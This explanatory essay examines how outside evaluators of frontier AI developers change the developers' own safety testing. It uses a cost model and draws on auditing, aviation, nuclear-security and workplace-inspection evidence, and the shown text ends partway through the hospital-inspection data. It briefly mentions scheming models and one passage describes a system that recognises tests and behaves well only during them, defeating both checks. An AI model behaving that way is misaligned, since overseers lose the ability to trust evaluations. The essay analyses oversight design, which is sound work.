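# External evaluators and developers' own internal verification: how reliance on one changes the other

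## Internal verification, external evaluation and reliance

Companies that develop frontier AI (general-purpose systems within about a year of the state of the art) test those systems with their own staff. Several also invite outsiders to test the systems or review the company's tests. Accountants, aircraft makers and food producers faced the question of how external checks affect internal ones long before AI developers did. A developer's teams may check less because they expect outsiders to catch what they miss, check more because they would rather find faults first, or check mainly what the outsiders look at.

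In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) surveyed outside assessment of AI developers at the turn of the year and judged that outsiders apply a fraction of the effort that the most sophisticated internal teams do. If an outside check led a developer to cut back its own work even modestly, the model could therefore end up less well examined than before. Brundage and colleagues hold that auditing complements internal safety work rather than replacing it, as does the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). That is a view about how the two should fit together, and whether developers or others behave that way is an empirical question.

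### The three lines inside an organisation

Internal verification is all the work an organisation's own staff do to check whether its product and safety controls are as safe as it claims. Brundage and colleagues use "verification" more narrowly, to mean confirming one specific claim, such as how much computing power was used to train a model. An external evaluator is a company, non-profit or government institute outside the developer that tests the developer's models or safeguards. An overseer is any outsider whose judgement the organisation depends on, including evaluators, regulators, auditors and certifiers.

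Large companies commonly use the Three Lines Model, from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the internal auditors' professional body, to decide who checks what. The IIA's position paper on the model assigns the first line to the people who make and deliver the product and are responsible for managing its risks. At an AI developer, these are the researchers and engineers who train a model. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, points out that the people who build a model often also test it during training, and that they have strong incentives to move quickly.

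The second line consists of specialists in risk, security or compliance who support, monitor and challenge the builders. For example, a separate team does second-line work when it tests a finished model with prompts the builders have never seen. These specialists are still part of management and, according to the IIA's paper, are never fully independent of it, whatever their reporting lines.

The third line is internal audit, a unit that reports to the board, not to management, on whether the organisation's controls work. Schuett explains that the chief risk officer tells the board how much risk there is, while the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that report, which may, for instance, rest on a flawed method. People also use "internal audit" loosely for any audit carried out by insiders, but those insiders may report to the managers whose work they examine.

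The lines in the Three Lines Model are roles that operate at the same time, and one team can hold both first-line and second-line roles. The IIA replaced its paper on the model in July 2026, but the new version keeps the core structure, according to *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026). External assurance providers sit outside all three lines and come in to meet legal expectations or at the request of the board or management.

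AI developers fit this picture only partly. Schuett, working from public information, found no sign that the frontier developers had an internal audit function. If that is right, a board that wants a view independent of management has to get it from outside the company, and the external evaluator takes the place of internal audit without having its permanent access to people and records.

### The evaluators, and the documents they work with

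External evaluators are few and mostly small. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own. Beth Barnes founded it in 2022 after leaving OpenAI. TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* (2024) reports that it began inside another non-profit as ARC Evals. Apollo Research specialises in scheming, where a model pursues its own aims while appearing to cooperate. Transluce is a non-profit research laboratory that studies how AI systems behave, and Irregular is a company that tests what models can do in cyberattacks. The British and American governments also have their own evaluators, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* (2025) reports that the US institute is part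 of the Department of Commerce and reached testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. Brundage and colleagues credit the two government institutes with finding safety problems before release that the developers then fixed, which is decent evidence that external evaluators find problems developers have missed.

In a newer arrangement, embedded evaluators from an outside organization work inside the developer for weeks or months with access to internal systems. Anthropic announced the first such partnership, with the consulting firm Accenture, in September 2026, and OpenAI has also promised to bring in embedded assessors.

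A safety framework is a developer's published policy for deciding how dangerous a model is and what must be in place before the company goes further with it. Examples include OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In the usual procedure, as described by the Frontier Model Forum, internal teams first test whether a model crosses a capability threshold, such as giving substantial help to someone building a biological weapon. If it does, they add safeguards, test how well those work, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Outsiders can contribute at either stage, and many developers have said they will let them. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites the commitments announced at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, which include support for third-party evaluation.

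Developers publish a system card with a model to report its safety tests and their results. System cards often mention outside evaluators too, but NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) found that details of how the results were produced can be scant. A reader who learns from a system card that an outsider tested for some risk usually can't tell whether the developer expanded, reduced or dropped its own test for that risk.

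### Testing, reviewing and auditing

"External evaluation" covers at least three activities, and they bear on internal verification in different ways.

Outside evaluators can test the model itself, using methods they choose. Before the release of GPT-5 in 2025, METR estimated how long a task the model could complete unaided, and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran its own test of the model's practical virology knowledge. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes these as additions to the tests its Preparedness Framework already calls for. The company also had biology specialists devise their own scenarios, try them on a version of the model that refuses nothing, and score how much it would help a novice.

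An outsider can instead review the developer's tests. OpenAI chose this for gpt-oss, a model whose weights it planned to publish, which would let anyone retrain it. To see how dangerous a malicious user could make the model in biology or cyberattack, OpenAI's staff tried to retrain it for those purposes themselves. Few organisations outside the large laboratories have the equipment to repeat such an experiment. OpenAI therefore spent several weeks sharing its methods and results with outside assessors, changed the experiment in response to some of their recommendations, and published its reasons for declining others. This is a sensible way to use scarce expertise, but, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges, a review of method can't catch mistakes that only show up when someone runs the test.

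An audit checks an organisation's claims and practices against a standard, using evidence the public does not see. Auditing is the least developed of the three in AI. Anthropic's sabotage risk report assessed the danger of sabotage by its own models. METR reviewed the report, and Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. Calling it an audit is arguably generous, since it dealt much more with the claims in a document than with the company's practices. Brundage and colleagues know of no established precedent for outsiders assessing a frontier developer's risk culture or internal processes.

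A developer that asks outsiders to review its testing still has to do that testing. Outsiders who run their own tests need only the model, so the developer could in principle have done no testing beforehand. In what the Frontier Model Forum calls supplementation, external specialists design and run tests for the developer's internal use, so that the developer needn't keep a large permanent team for every kind of risk. This is in slight tension with the Forum's statement that outside assessment does not replace internal processes, but the two are compatible if the developer keeps enough expertise to judge the specialists' work.

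### Reliance, substitution and complementarity

Reliance means treating another party's check as a reason to do less checking oneself. A writer who knows that an editor will read every line of a manuscript proofreads it once instead of three times. This is substitution, where internal checking falls because someone outside is also checking. Another writer, who would be mortified if the editor found a misspelt name, reads the manuscript an extra time. This is complementarity, where internal checking rises. A third writer has learned that the editor cares about commas, and so checks the commas closely and never looks at the dates. This writer might spend as many hours proofreading as before, so hours alone are a poor measure of how outside checking changes internal checking.

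External evaluation can reduce errors overall even when it partly replaces internal verification. As a made-up example, suppose a manuscript contains 100 errors, a careful writer finds 80 of them, and an editor finds 80 per cent of whatever is left. The editor reduces the number of errors that reach print from 20 to 4. If the writer becomes less careful because there is an editor, and finds only 50, then 10 errors reach print, which is worse than 4 but still better than the 20 without an editor.

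A hurried editor might find only 20 per cent of the errors the writer leaves. If the writer works at full effort and finds 80 errors, 16 reach print, compared with 20 without an editor. If the writer finds only 75, 25 errors go to the editor and 20 reach print, the same as without an editor. If the writer finds fewer than 75, the book is worse than if nobody had hired an editor. A weak outside check therefore does harm if it leads to more than a small cut in internal checking, and judging by Brundage and colleagues' account of the effort involved, outside checks on AI developers are currently weak.

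The sums also assume that the editor is as likely to catch the errors the writer missed as any others. But if both believe the same wrong spelling of a name is right, neither will correct it, however often they read the text. When two checks share blind spots like this, together they catch far fewer errors than calculated. This is a common-mode failure, in which one cause makes several checks miss the same fault.

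### When reliance is justified

Internal auditors accept reliance on others' work. Schuett cites the IIA's professional standards, which require the head of internal audit to coordinate with other assurance providers, inside and outside the company, and to consider relying on their work. The IIA's *Statements of Position* (2026) also treats reliance among the three lines as a way to improve the coverage of risk. Working without coordination or reliance is expensive and can be self-defeating, because boards that receive many uncoordinated reports suffer what the profession calls assurance fatigue, and the reports still leave gaps.

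Reliance is justified when the outsider knows more about the matter than the organisation does and has agreed to check it. For example, a government institute has lawful access to classified knowledge about nuclear weapons that a developer's staff may lack. If the institute has agreed in writing to test a model's nuclear knowledge, the developer loses little by leaving that test to it. The developer's staff have no reason to stop their own checks if the outsider never agreed to do them or knows less than they do.

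Unjustified reliance arises when each side assumes that the other has checked. For example, a developer's safeguards team might see "external biology testing" on the release schedule and assume that it covers the filter meant to block dangerous questions. The evaluators, who wanted to measure what the model knows, might have tested it with the filter switched off and assumed that the company tests its own filters. Nobody would then have tested the filter. This example is invented, but Brundage and colleagues found that outside assessments concentrate on models and comparatively rarely examine safeguards, platform-level controls or safety culture. A developer that assumes an outsider has covered one of those is therefore probably wrong.

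External evaluators also rely on developers. The assessors of gpt-oss trusted that OpenAI had run its experiment as described, and at the lower levels of assurance in Brundage and colleagues' scheme, an auditor depends heavily on what the company supplies. Some regulators formalize this reliance through delegated approval, letting a company's own staff certify compliance on the regulator's behalf, as the US Federal Aviation Administration has done with Boeing. Dependence, pressure and a shared outlook can each lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the interests of the industry it regulates.

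Reliance that was justified at first can also become unjustified. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their systems, often without giving outsiders access for a new assessment. Suppose a developer drops an internal test in March because an evaluator has just run a better one. If the developer updates the model three times by June without a new evaluation, neither of them will have tested the version people are using.

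## Predicting how an outside check changes internal checking

The calculation about the writer and the editor rested on the assumption that the writer grows careless. Whether a developer would do the same depends on what it stands to lose, and a small model of its costs can make that relationship precise. The model is an illustration with invented numbers, so it can show which way internal checking should move and why, but not how far it moves at any real company.

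### One developer and one outsider

Suppose an AI system has a dangerous fault, and let p be the probability that the developer's own staff find it before release. Staff find easy faults first and take longer to find the rest, so let the search cost a·p²/2, where a sets how expensive checking is. If a is 100, raising p from 0 to 0.5 costs 12.5, and raising it from 0.5 to 1 costs another 37.5.

If the staff miss the fault, an outsider catches it with probability q. The developer then loses K, which covers a late repair, a delayed launch and perhaps an embarrassing paragraph in somebody's report. If nobody catches the fault, the developer loses L. That covers lawsuits, lost customers and emergency repairs, scaled down for the chance that the fault never comes to light. The developer's total expected cost is

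a·p²/2 + (1 − p)·[qK + (1 − q)L]

The square bracket is what the developer expects to lose on a fault that its staff miss. Searching a little harder costs a·p for each unit of p gained, and saves the amount in the bracket. The developer therefore keeps searching until the two are equal, which gives

p = [qK + (1 − q)L] / a

as long as neither K nor L is larger than a. A better outsider has a higher q, which shifts weight in the bracket from L to K. If K is below L, the bracket shrinks and internal checking falls, which is substitution. If K is above L, the bracket grows and internal checking rises, which is complementarity.

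Take a = 100 and L = 80, and compare a developer working alone with one whose outsider catches half of whatever is left.

| Arrangement | Developer finds | Nobody finds | Developer's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outsider | 80% | 20% | 48 |
| Outsider, K = 20 | 50% | 25% | 37.5 |
| Outsider, K = 80 | 80% | 10% | 48 |
| Outsider, K = 100 | 90% | 5% | 49.5 |

When K is 20, the developer cuts its own checking so far that more faults reach the public than with no outsider, unless the outsider catches more than two thirds of the faults the developer leaves. The public is worst off when the outsider catches a third of them, in which case almost 27 per cent of all faults get through.

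One would expect a K of 20 where an evaluator reports privately and the developer has time to patch the system quietly. K can also exceed L, meaning that the developer loses more if an outsider finds the fault than if it releases the fault. This can happen because a regulator who finds a fault can block the launch and an evaluator can publish it, whereas the people harmed by an undiscovered fault may never trace the harm to the developer.

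In the last column of the table, the developer saves money when K is 20 and loses money when K is 100. This is a little worrying because, with these costs, an outsider's presence benefits the developer exactly when it leads the developer to check less. A developer free to choose its evaluators would then pick the arrangement that weakens its own checking and turn down the one that strengthens it. Real developers have other reasons to invite outsiders, such as winning customers' trust, so this is at most a tendency. It is still a good reason to ask who decides what happens after an evaluator finds something.

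A careless developer, on the other hand, does little checking that an outsider could displace. In this model, an outsider can increase the number of missed faults only if the developer would have found more than half of them alone. Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, studied a team of identical checkers who each suffer the same punishment if everyone misses an error. Adding a member always lowers the effort of the others. It also makes the team less reliable, unless a 1 per cent rise in a checker's chance of missing the error cuts the marginal cost of effort by more than 1 per cent. With the quadratic costs used above, that condition fails once each checker catches more than half of the errors, the same threshold as for the developer.

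In Cheng's version, every checker can also reduce their effort, while the illustration holds the outsider's q fixed. An evaluator who thinks highly of a developer's safety team may test less too, so that both checks weaken. In *Strategic interaction in auditing*, Pae and Yoo (2001) likewise treat a company's spending on internal controls and its auditor's effort as choices that affect each other.

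### Third parties, deterrence and learning

The loss L covers only what a fault costs the developer. Suppose that each fault nobody finds also costs the public 400. When K is 20, the outsider's arrival saves the developer an average of 10.5 per fault, but five more faults in every hundred go unfound, which costs the public an average of 20 per fault. The developer would be acting sensibly in its own interest, but the arrangement would be bad overall because the public would lose more than the developer saved.

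The model also starts with the fault already in the system. Engineers who expect an outsider to look may build more carefully. If they introduced a fifth fewer faults, the number reaching the public would be the same as without the outsider, even though the developer finds only half of the faults.

An evaluator's report may also describe a test the staff hadn't thought of, which makes later checking easier. When K is 20 and q is 0.5, cutting a by a sixth raises p from 0.5 to 0.6 and brings the share that nobody finds back down to 20 per cent. But a team that leaves a test to outsiders for several years may forget how to run it.

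Deterrence and learning are the main reasons not to treat the 25 per cent as a forecast. Only measurement can show whether they outweigh the slackening, and researchers have measured this in financial audits and safety inspections.

### When both checks miss the same fault

If the developer and the external evaluator each catch 80 per cent of faults and their misses are independent, both miss a given fault with probability 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent. If their misses instead have a correlation of 0.5, where 0 means independence and 1 means they always miss the same faults, the probability is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 12 per cent. Three times as many faults then get past both checks, even though each check still catches 80 per cent.

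Of every hundred faults, the developer misses 20, and the outsider now catches only 8 of those. The model's q, the chance that the outsider catches a fault the developer missed, has therefore dropped from 0.8 to 0.4, and the outsider's general record would not reveal the drop. A developer with K at 20 that overrates the outsider, believing q is still 0.8, will find just 32 per cent of faults itself. If the outsider catches 40 per cent of the rest, about 41 per cent of all faults reach the public, compared with 26 per cent if the developer had known the true figure. The 41 is somewhat too high, since a developer that checks less leaves easier faults for the outsider to find.

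Engineers have repeatedly multiplied failure rates that are not independent, even though they know this is an error. If one part fails with probability 0.0001, multiplication gives 0.00000001 for two such parts failing together. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, explains that this calculation lets manufacturers claim far more reliability than a laboratory test could demonstrate. In 1982 volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747 over the Indian Ocean. The industry had thought this so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault. In 1996 a number too large for the Ariane 5 rocket's guidance computer shut down both the computer and its backup within milliseconds of each other, because the two were identical.

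Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, separates failures that one part induces in the next from failures that share an outside cause, such as the ash. Checks on AI systems could fail in either way. If a developer misdescribes its system to an evaluator, the evaluator repeats the mistake. If the system can recognise tests and behaves well during them, it is a common cause that defeats both the developer's testers and the evaluator's. A contractor that serves several developers would bring the same oversights to each.

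As one remedy, Downer discusses testing two parts as a single system and counting how often they fail together. An AI developer could do something similar by planting known faults and counting how many both its own staff and the evaluator miss. It can't calculate that number from their separate success rates.

### Shirking, common-mode failure and overcompensation

The best-known published argument that extra protection can backfire is Scott Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts pressed the United States to post more security forces at its nuclear sites. Sagan, a political scientist, argued that this could make the sites less secure through common-mode failure, shirking and overcompensation.

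Sagan used aircraft engines to explain common-mode failure. A second engine can keep an aircraft flying if the first one stops, but it can also catch fire and destroy the aircraft. He assumed that 40 per cent of engine failures are destructive in this way. Suppose each engine fails on one flight in a thousand. Then an aircraft with one engine is lost on about 1,000 flights in a million, one with two engines on about 800, and one with three on about 1,200. Sagan reports that Boeing used a similar analysis when it chose two engines for the 777. The same reasoning applies to giving an evaluator a copy of a model's weights, because each copy is one more that somebody could steal.

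In the illustration, shirking is the slackening that occurs when K is below L. Sagan pointed out that engineers who study reliability rarely consider shirking, because the duplicate parts in a machine, unlike people, can't be aware of one another. The design researcher Don Norman discussed the same point in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), using the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft. More than 100 people had reviewed the spacecraft before it crashed, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down. Norman suspected that the number of reviewers was part of the problem, but this is a guess about one crash, and the reviewers may instead have shared a blind spot.

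The illustration doesn't cover overcompensation, in which people keep checking as before but use the added safety to do something riskier. Sagan's main case was the space shuttle Challenger, which NASA launched in unusual cold in January 1986. Managers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, at first supported a delay because the cold might stiffen a rubber seal. All four senior managers changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them that there was a second seal behind it, but the cold disabled both. Other accounts of the decision put more weight on pressure to launch, or on NASA's rules about what counted as evidence, so overcompensation is one of several possible explanations. An AI developer would overcompensate if an outside evaluation led it to release a more dangerous system than it otherwise would.

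The nuclear security specialist Matthew Bunn accepted that these effects exist but doubted their size. Sagan's figures for shirking start with one guard who is 75 per cent effective and subtract 15 percentage points from every guard's effectiveness for each guard added, so with six guards each one's effectiveness is zero. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, multiplied by 0.85 for each added guard instead of subtracting 0.15, and the collapse disappeared. If the guards act independently, the effectiveness of Sagan's force peaks at 84 per cent with two guards, while that of Bunn's climbs to about 92 per cent with five and then declines slowly. With a 5 per cent reduction per added guard, it gets close to 100 per cent and stays there over the range he plotted. The collapse in Sagan's result therefore came from his choice of formula, and Bunn knew of no public data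 that could justify either formula.

Bunn also thought that adding guards might make each guard more effective. Guards at some American nuclear plants had told interviewers that they would probably run from an attack because they expected to be hopelessly outgunned, but with enough colleagues they might stay and fight. A similar effect could plausibly occur inside an AI developer. A safety team that keeps losing arguments about launch dates has little reason to look harder for faults, but it has more reason if an outside evaluator is likely to find the same faults and support the team. Internal checking could then increase even with K below L.

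Bunn proposed settling the matter with the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already stage, in exercises designed by people independent of the guards. He also objected to discussing effectiveness without specifying the threat, since a force that can beat three attackers may be useless against ten. Similarly, p and q can vary by field. An evaluator may catch nearly everything in one field and almost nothing in another, and an average of the two rates would mislead a developer about both fields.

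In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) tested Sagan's three mechanisms in a computer simulation and found support for two. The simulation begins with eight guards at sites that need ten, and administrators keep hiring as long as people perceive a gap in security. To represent common-mode failure, Ghaffarzadegan let terrorists infiltrate the guard force and made infiltration more likely once there were more guards than managers could supervise. Security improved at first but fell before it reached the target, and administrators responded by hiring more guards, which made the problem worse. When he let supervision grow along with the force, the problem went away.

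Shirking by itself caused waste rather than a backfire, though it made infiltration worse when the two operated together. Ghaffarzadegan assumed that guards drop to 70 per cent effectiveness when there are 20 per cent more of them than needed, and to 55 per cent when there are twice as many. If ten guards are needed, twelve therefore do the work of only 8.4. The simulated sites recover because administrators keep hiring, and the force returns to full strength at about seventeen or eighteen guards. An AI developer with one outside evaluator and a few weeks before launch cannot make up the loss this way.

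Overcompensation was the mechanism that did not produce a backfire. As security improved, the simulated administrators opened more risky facilities, which kept using up the margin the new guards had created. The system then stayed near its limit, and infiltration could easily push it past that limit, however weak the terrorists had been at the start. The simulation contains only what its author put into it, so it shows that Sagan's mechanisms are coherent and how they interact, but provides no evidence of how common they are.

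### Effort that the outsider can see

A developer may also shift effort from one kind of checking to another without changing the total. *Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight* (Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson, 2007) models a government agency that writes a rule and an overseer that can only accept or reject it. The overseer sees some of the agency's work and has to guess at the rest. American courts, for instance, can tell whether an agency compiled a detailed record and answered objections, but may be poor judges of its scientific analysis. In the model, the agency puts too much effort into work the overseer can see and too little into the rest. The rules still get better overall whenever oversight changes the agency's behaviour.

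The earlier illustration gives a similar result with two equally common kinds of fault. Suppose the developer has enough staff to find 80 per cent of each. An outsider with q at 0.5 and K at 100 now looks for only one kind, and the developer can't hire more staff. If the two values of p must still add up to 1.6, the developer's best choice is to find 85 per cent of the kind the outsider looks for and 75 per cent of the other. Then 7.5 per cent of the first kind and 25 per cent of the second reach the public, compared with 20 per cent of each before. Fewer faults reach the public in total, but the public is worse off if a fault of the second kind does more than two and a half times as much harm as one of the first.

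Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson see promise in a more expert overseer and in easier ways for the agency to show its work. They expect little from compulsory disclosure, because an agency in their model has no reason to hide effort. That conclusion only partly applies to AI developers. A developer has good reason to let an evaluator see careful testing, but if K is large, it may have a strong reason to withhold the results.

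### Minimum standards and auditors who might collude

One way to stop internal checking from falling is to set a minimum for it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a general-purpose AI developer and the specialist companies that adapt its system for particular uses. They share the revenue, and each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds. If a regulator sets a safety minimum for the specialists alone, the developer can invest less in safety, because the specialists must make up the difference to comply. When the minimum is low, the finished product can end up less safe than with no rule. In a numerical example with three specialists, this happened to two of them. Adding a minimum for the developer prevented the drop in safety.

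Laufer and colleagues' model has a second producer in place of the illustration's outside checker, but the temptation and the remedy are the same. If someone could hold the developer to finding 80 per cent of faults, an outsider who catches half of the rest would cut the share reaching the public to 10 per cent, however small K was. To enforce this, someone would have to know whether the developer really finds 80 per cent.

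*Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993) models shareholders who use auditors' reports to control a manager who knows more about the business than they do. The manager can bribe internal auditors, who cost nothing, but external auditors, who charge for their work, never collude. The best contract may call for external audits at random, presumably because occasional audits cost less than constant ones and still make collusion risky. At an AI developer, the bribe could be a promotion instead of cash, since the people who want to launch a system may also decide who gets promoted. The assumption that outsiders never collude is harder to accept for evaluators who depend on a developer for income or access.

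Kofman and Lawarree also found that punishing the manager more harshly raises the bribe he is willing to pay, which makes collusion more expensive to prevent. This complicates the obvious advice from the illustration, which is to raise K. A developer that stands to lose 100 when an outsider finds a fault will search harder for faults, but will also gain more by restricting what the outsider can examine. If it halved q from 0.5 to 0.25, it would find 85 per cent of faults itself and about 11 per cent would reach the public. That is about twice the 5 per cent with full access, though still well below the 20 per cent with no outsider.

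## Comparing the prediction with measured audits and inspections

Testing the illustration directly would require measuring p, the share of faults an organisation finds for itself, both with and without an outsider. Organisations rarely record p, so most researchers have measured the harm that gets past everyone, such as injuries or deaths. As in the example of the writer and the editor, that harm can fall even while internal checking gets worse, but only as long as the outsider keeps checking.

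Timing can help show whether the outsider or the organisation is responsible for an improvement. If harm stays low for years after an inspector leaves, the organisation must have changed something itself, because the inspector is no longer there to catch faults.

### Company accounts with and without the auditor

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and other companies. Section 404(a) of the Act requires managers to assess and report on their company's internal controls, the procedures that keep its accounts accurate. Section 404(b) requires the company's independent auditor to report on them as well. In July 2010 Congress permanently exempted companies with less than $75 million of publicly held shares from Section 404(b), according to *Internal Controls* (2013), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). Managers of exempt companies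 must still assess their own controls, which makes these companies a useful comparison with those that need an auditor's report too.

Bedard and Graham (2011), in *Detection and Severity Classifications of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Internal Control Deficiencies*, used data on individual control weaknesses to study companies that had both checks. Auditors had detected about three-quarters of the weaknesses that companies had not yet corrected. Companies also tended to grade a weakness as less severe than their auditors did. The grade matters because a company must disclose a "material weakness", the most serious kind, but does not have to disclose lesser ones.

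These companies may have found more than a quarter of their own weaknesses, because the count leaves out those they had already fixed. In an invented example, a company has 100 weaknesses, finds 80 and repairs 75 before the auditor starts. The auditor then finds 15 of the 20 that the company missed. Twenty known weaknesses remain open, and the auditor found three-quarters of them, although the company found 80 per cent of the original hundred. The study also included no companies without an auditor, so it can't show whether these companies would have looked harder on their own. It is better evidence about severity, because the company and the auditor were judging the same weakness.

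*Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) compares what companies save when they are exempt from the auditor's check with the cost of companies misreporting the state of their controls. The paper estimates the savings by comparing how audit fees rose at exempt and non-exempt companies between 2003 and 2014, according to freewritings.law (2018), a website on securities law. Exempt companies together saved $388 million in fees from 2007 to 2014. Companies that left weaknesses in their controls unrepaired had $719 million less in operating performance, nearly twice the savings. Companies that failed to disclose weaknesses also delayed a $935 million fall in their market value.

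The two costs can't be added into a single loss because a delayed fall in a share price mostly moves money between investors. Someone who sells before the bad news gains roughly what the buyer loses. The $719 million is more relevant here because it concerns faults that stayed in place.

These results suggest complementarity, in that some managers who expected no auditor either didn't look properly for weaknesses or didn't act on what they found. Part of the difference could also come from auditors catching weaknesses that managers would have missed anyway. The main limitation of the design is that companies were exempted by size rather than at random, and small companies differ from large ones in many ways. Researchers also can't observe undisclosed weaknesses directly, so they have to estimate how many companies had them.

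There is also evidence on the other side. *Is SOX 404(A) management internal control reporting an effective alternative* compares two groups of companies worth less than $150 million. The smaller companies, which were never required to have the auditor's check, became subject to management reporting under Section 404(a). Their likelihood of a material misstatement then fell significantly more than it did at the slightly larger companies. Two measures of how far managers had used their discretion to shift revenue and profit between periods also fell significantly more. But the larger companies had begun reporting on their controls about three years earlier and may have had less room to improve.

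Both findings could be right. Having to examine the controls and sign a report may improve most companies, while an auditor still matters for the minority whose managers sign without examining anything. If so, requiring an AI developer to sign its own safety assessment would do some good even before anyone hired an evaluator.

### Injuries after a workplace inspection

Safety inspectors often visit a workplace because someone has just been hurt there. Injuries tend to fall after an unusually bad period even without an inspection, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the inspection's effect. California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, avoided this problem between 1996 and 2006 by randomly choosing some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect.

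Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that Cal/OSHA had not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4 per cent relative to the comparison group, and their cost fell by 26 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the reduction in injuries runs from about 2 to 18 per cent, so the true effect could be slight or large. They found no sign that the inspections reduced sales or jobs, or raised the risk of closing.

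Although the inspections were random, the researchers had to build a nonrandom comparison group from uninspected firms in the same industry and region because they didn't know which workplaces had been in the draw, according to the US Department of Labor's review of the study, published under the same title. Inspectors also had some discretion over whether to visit a workplace on the list. The review rated the causal evidence as moderate, though it noted that injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections.

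Levine (2012), who presented the findings to a congressional subcommittee, reported that the decline lasted at least five years, the longest period the team studied. He gave three possible reasons for better compliance: employers fixed the violations that inspectors found, learned something from them, or became more aware of safety. All three are changes inside the firm, but not all of them involve more checking. For example, a guard installed on a machine in the first year can still prevent injuries in the fifth, even if nobody has inspected the machine since.

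The same team later studied a federal lottery of 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) targeted workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate and decided by lottery whether to inspect many of them. Arnold Ventures, a foundation that supported the study, reports that workplaces chosen for inspection had 3 per cent fewer injuries involving days off work over that year and the next three. The result just missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.07, where p is here the probability of a result at least this large if inspections had no effect). OSHA inspected only about 80 per cent of the workplaces it chose, so the estimated effect of an actual inspection was a 4 per cent reduction, or 0.8 fewer injuries.

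That estimate is probably too low, because OSHA also inspected 24 per cent of the comparison workplaces within the next three years. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), the same researchers estimated that an inspection reduced serious injuries by 2.4, or 9 per cent, over five years. The longer period accounts for some of the increase, and an adjustment for the later inspections probably accounts for more. They also calculated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by sending inspectors where a visit would help most. The effect of an outside check therefore varies a good deal between workplaces, and the average is a poor guide to the effect at any particular one.

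Neither study measures the effect of knowing that an inspector might come, because the comparison workplaces faced that possibility too. Levine acknowledged this limitation of his method. If the prospect of a visit already makes employers more careful, having an inspectorate does more good than the estimated effect of a single visit.

### When an outside check changes the records

Levine and colleagues used workers' compensation claims instead of the injury logs that OSHA requires employers to keep, because inspections don't change the incentive to record claims. This choice matters for anyone who wants to repeat the work in another field. OSHA inspectors often find the logs incomplete and order employers to improve them, so an inspection can raise the number of recorded injuries while the workplace gets safer. In the late 1980s, after OSHA fined a few large plants millions of dollars for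 poor records, the injury rates that very large manufacturing plants reported more than doubled.

Hospitals have a similar problem. *The impact of hospital accreditation on quality measures* tracks measures before and after an accreditation survey, an inspection that decides whether a hospital meets an accrediting body's standards. Two of the three infection measures rose afterwards, one significantly. The paper attributes part of the rise to better surveillance, which would have found infections that staff used to miss.

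If an AI developer logged twice as many safety faults in the year after it invited an evaluator, that could mean its systems had got worse or its staff were looking harder. Someone judging the arrangement would need a measure that the developer's reporting habits don't affect, such as the share of deliberately planted faults that staff find.

Selection can mislead as badly as reporting. OSHA runs Voluntary Protection Programs for workplaces with strong safety practices, and members have injury rates well below their industry's average. Levine told the subcommittee that this wasn't convincing evidence that the programme works, because members need a below-average rate to join and to stay. He imagined 100 firms with average injury rates that all adopt the programme's methods, which have no effect. Two years later, some firms will have improved by chance, and only those can join, so the programme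 will seem to have made its members safer. A comparison between AI developers that volunteer for outside testing and those that don't would have much the same problem.

### Hospitals during an inspection week

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, inspects each of them unannounced every 18 to 36 months. Its surveyors stay for about a week, and everyone in the hospital knows they are there. AcademyHealth, an organisation for health services researchers, notes that many hospitals train their staff in "survey readiness", since losing accreditation can damage a hospital's reputation or even close it.

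Michael Barnett, Andrew Olenski and Anupam Jena used these surprise visits to study what staff do when someone is watching. According to HealthExec's *Mortality improves during surprise Joint Commission inspections*, they looked at patients on Medicare, the federal insurance scheme that mainly covers people over 65, who were admitted within three weeks of a visit between 2008 and 2012. The data covered 1,984 hospitals, with about 245,000 admissions in inspection weeks and 1.46 million in the surrounding weeks.

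The 30-day death rate was 7.21 per cent for patients admitted in ordinary weeks and 7.03 per cent for those admitted during an inspection. After adjusting for differences between the patients, the researchers estimated the gap at 0.12 percentage points, or about one death in every 830 admissions. The confidence interval runs from 0.01 to 0.22 points, so the effect might be close to zero. In major teaching hospitals the death rate fell further, from 6.41 per cent in ordinary weeks to 5.93 per cent during inspections.

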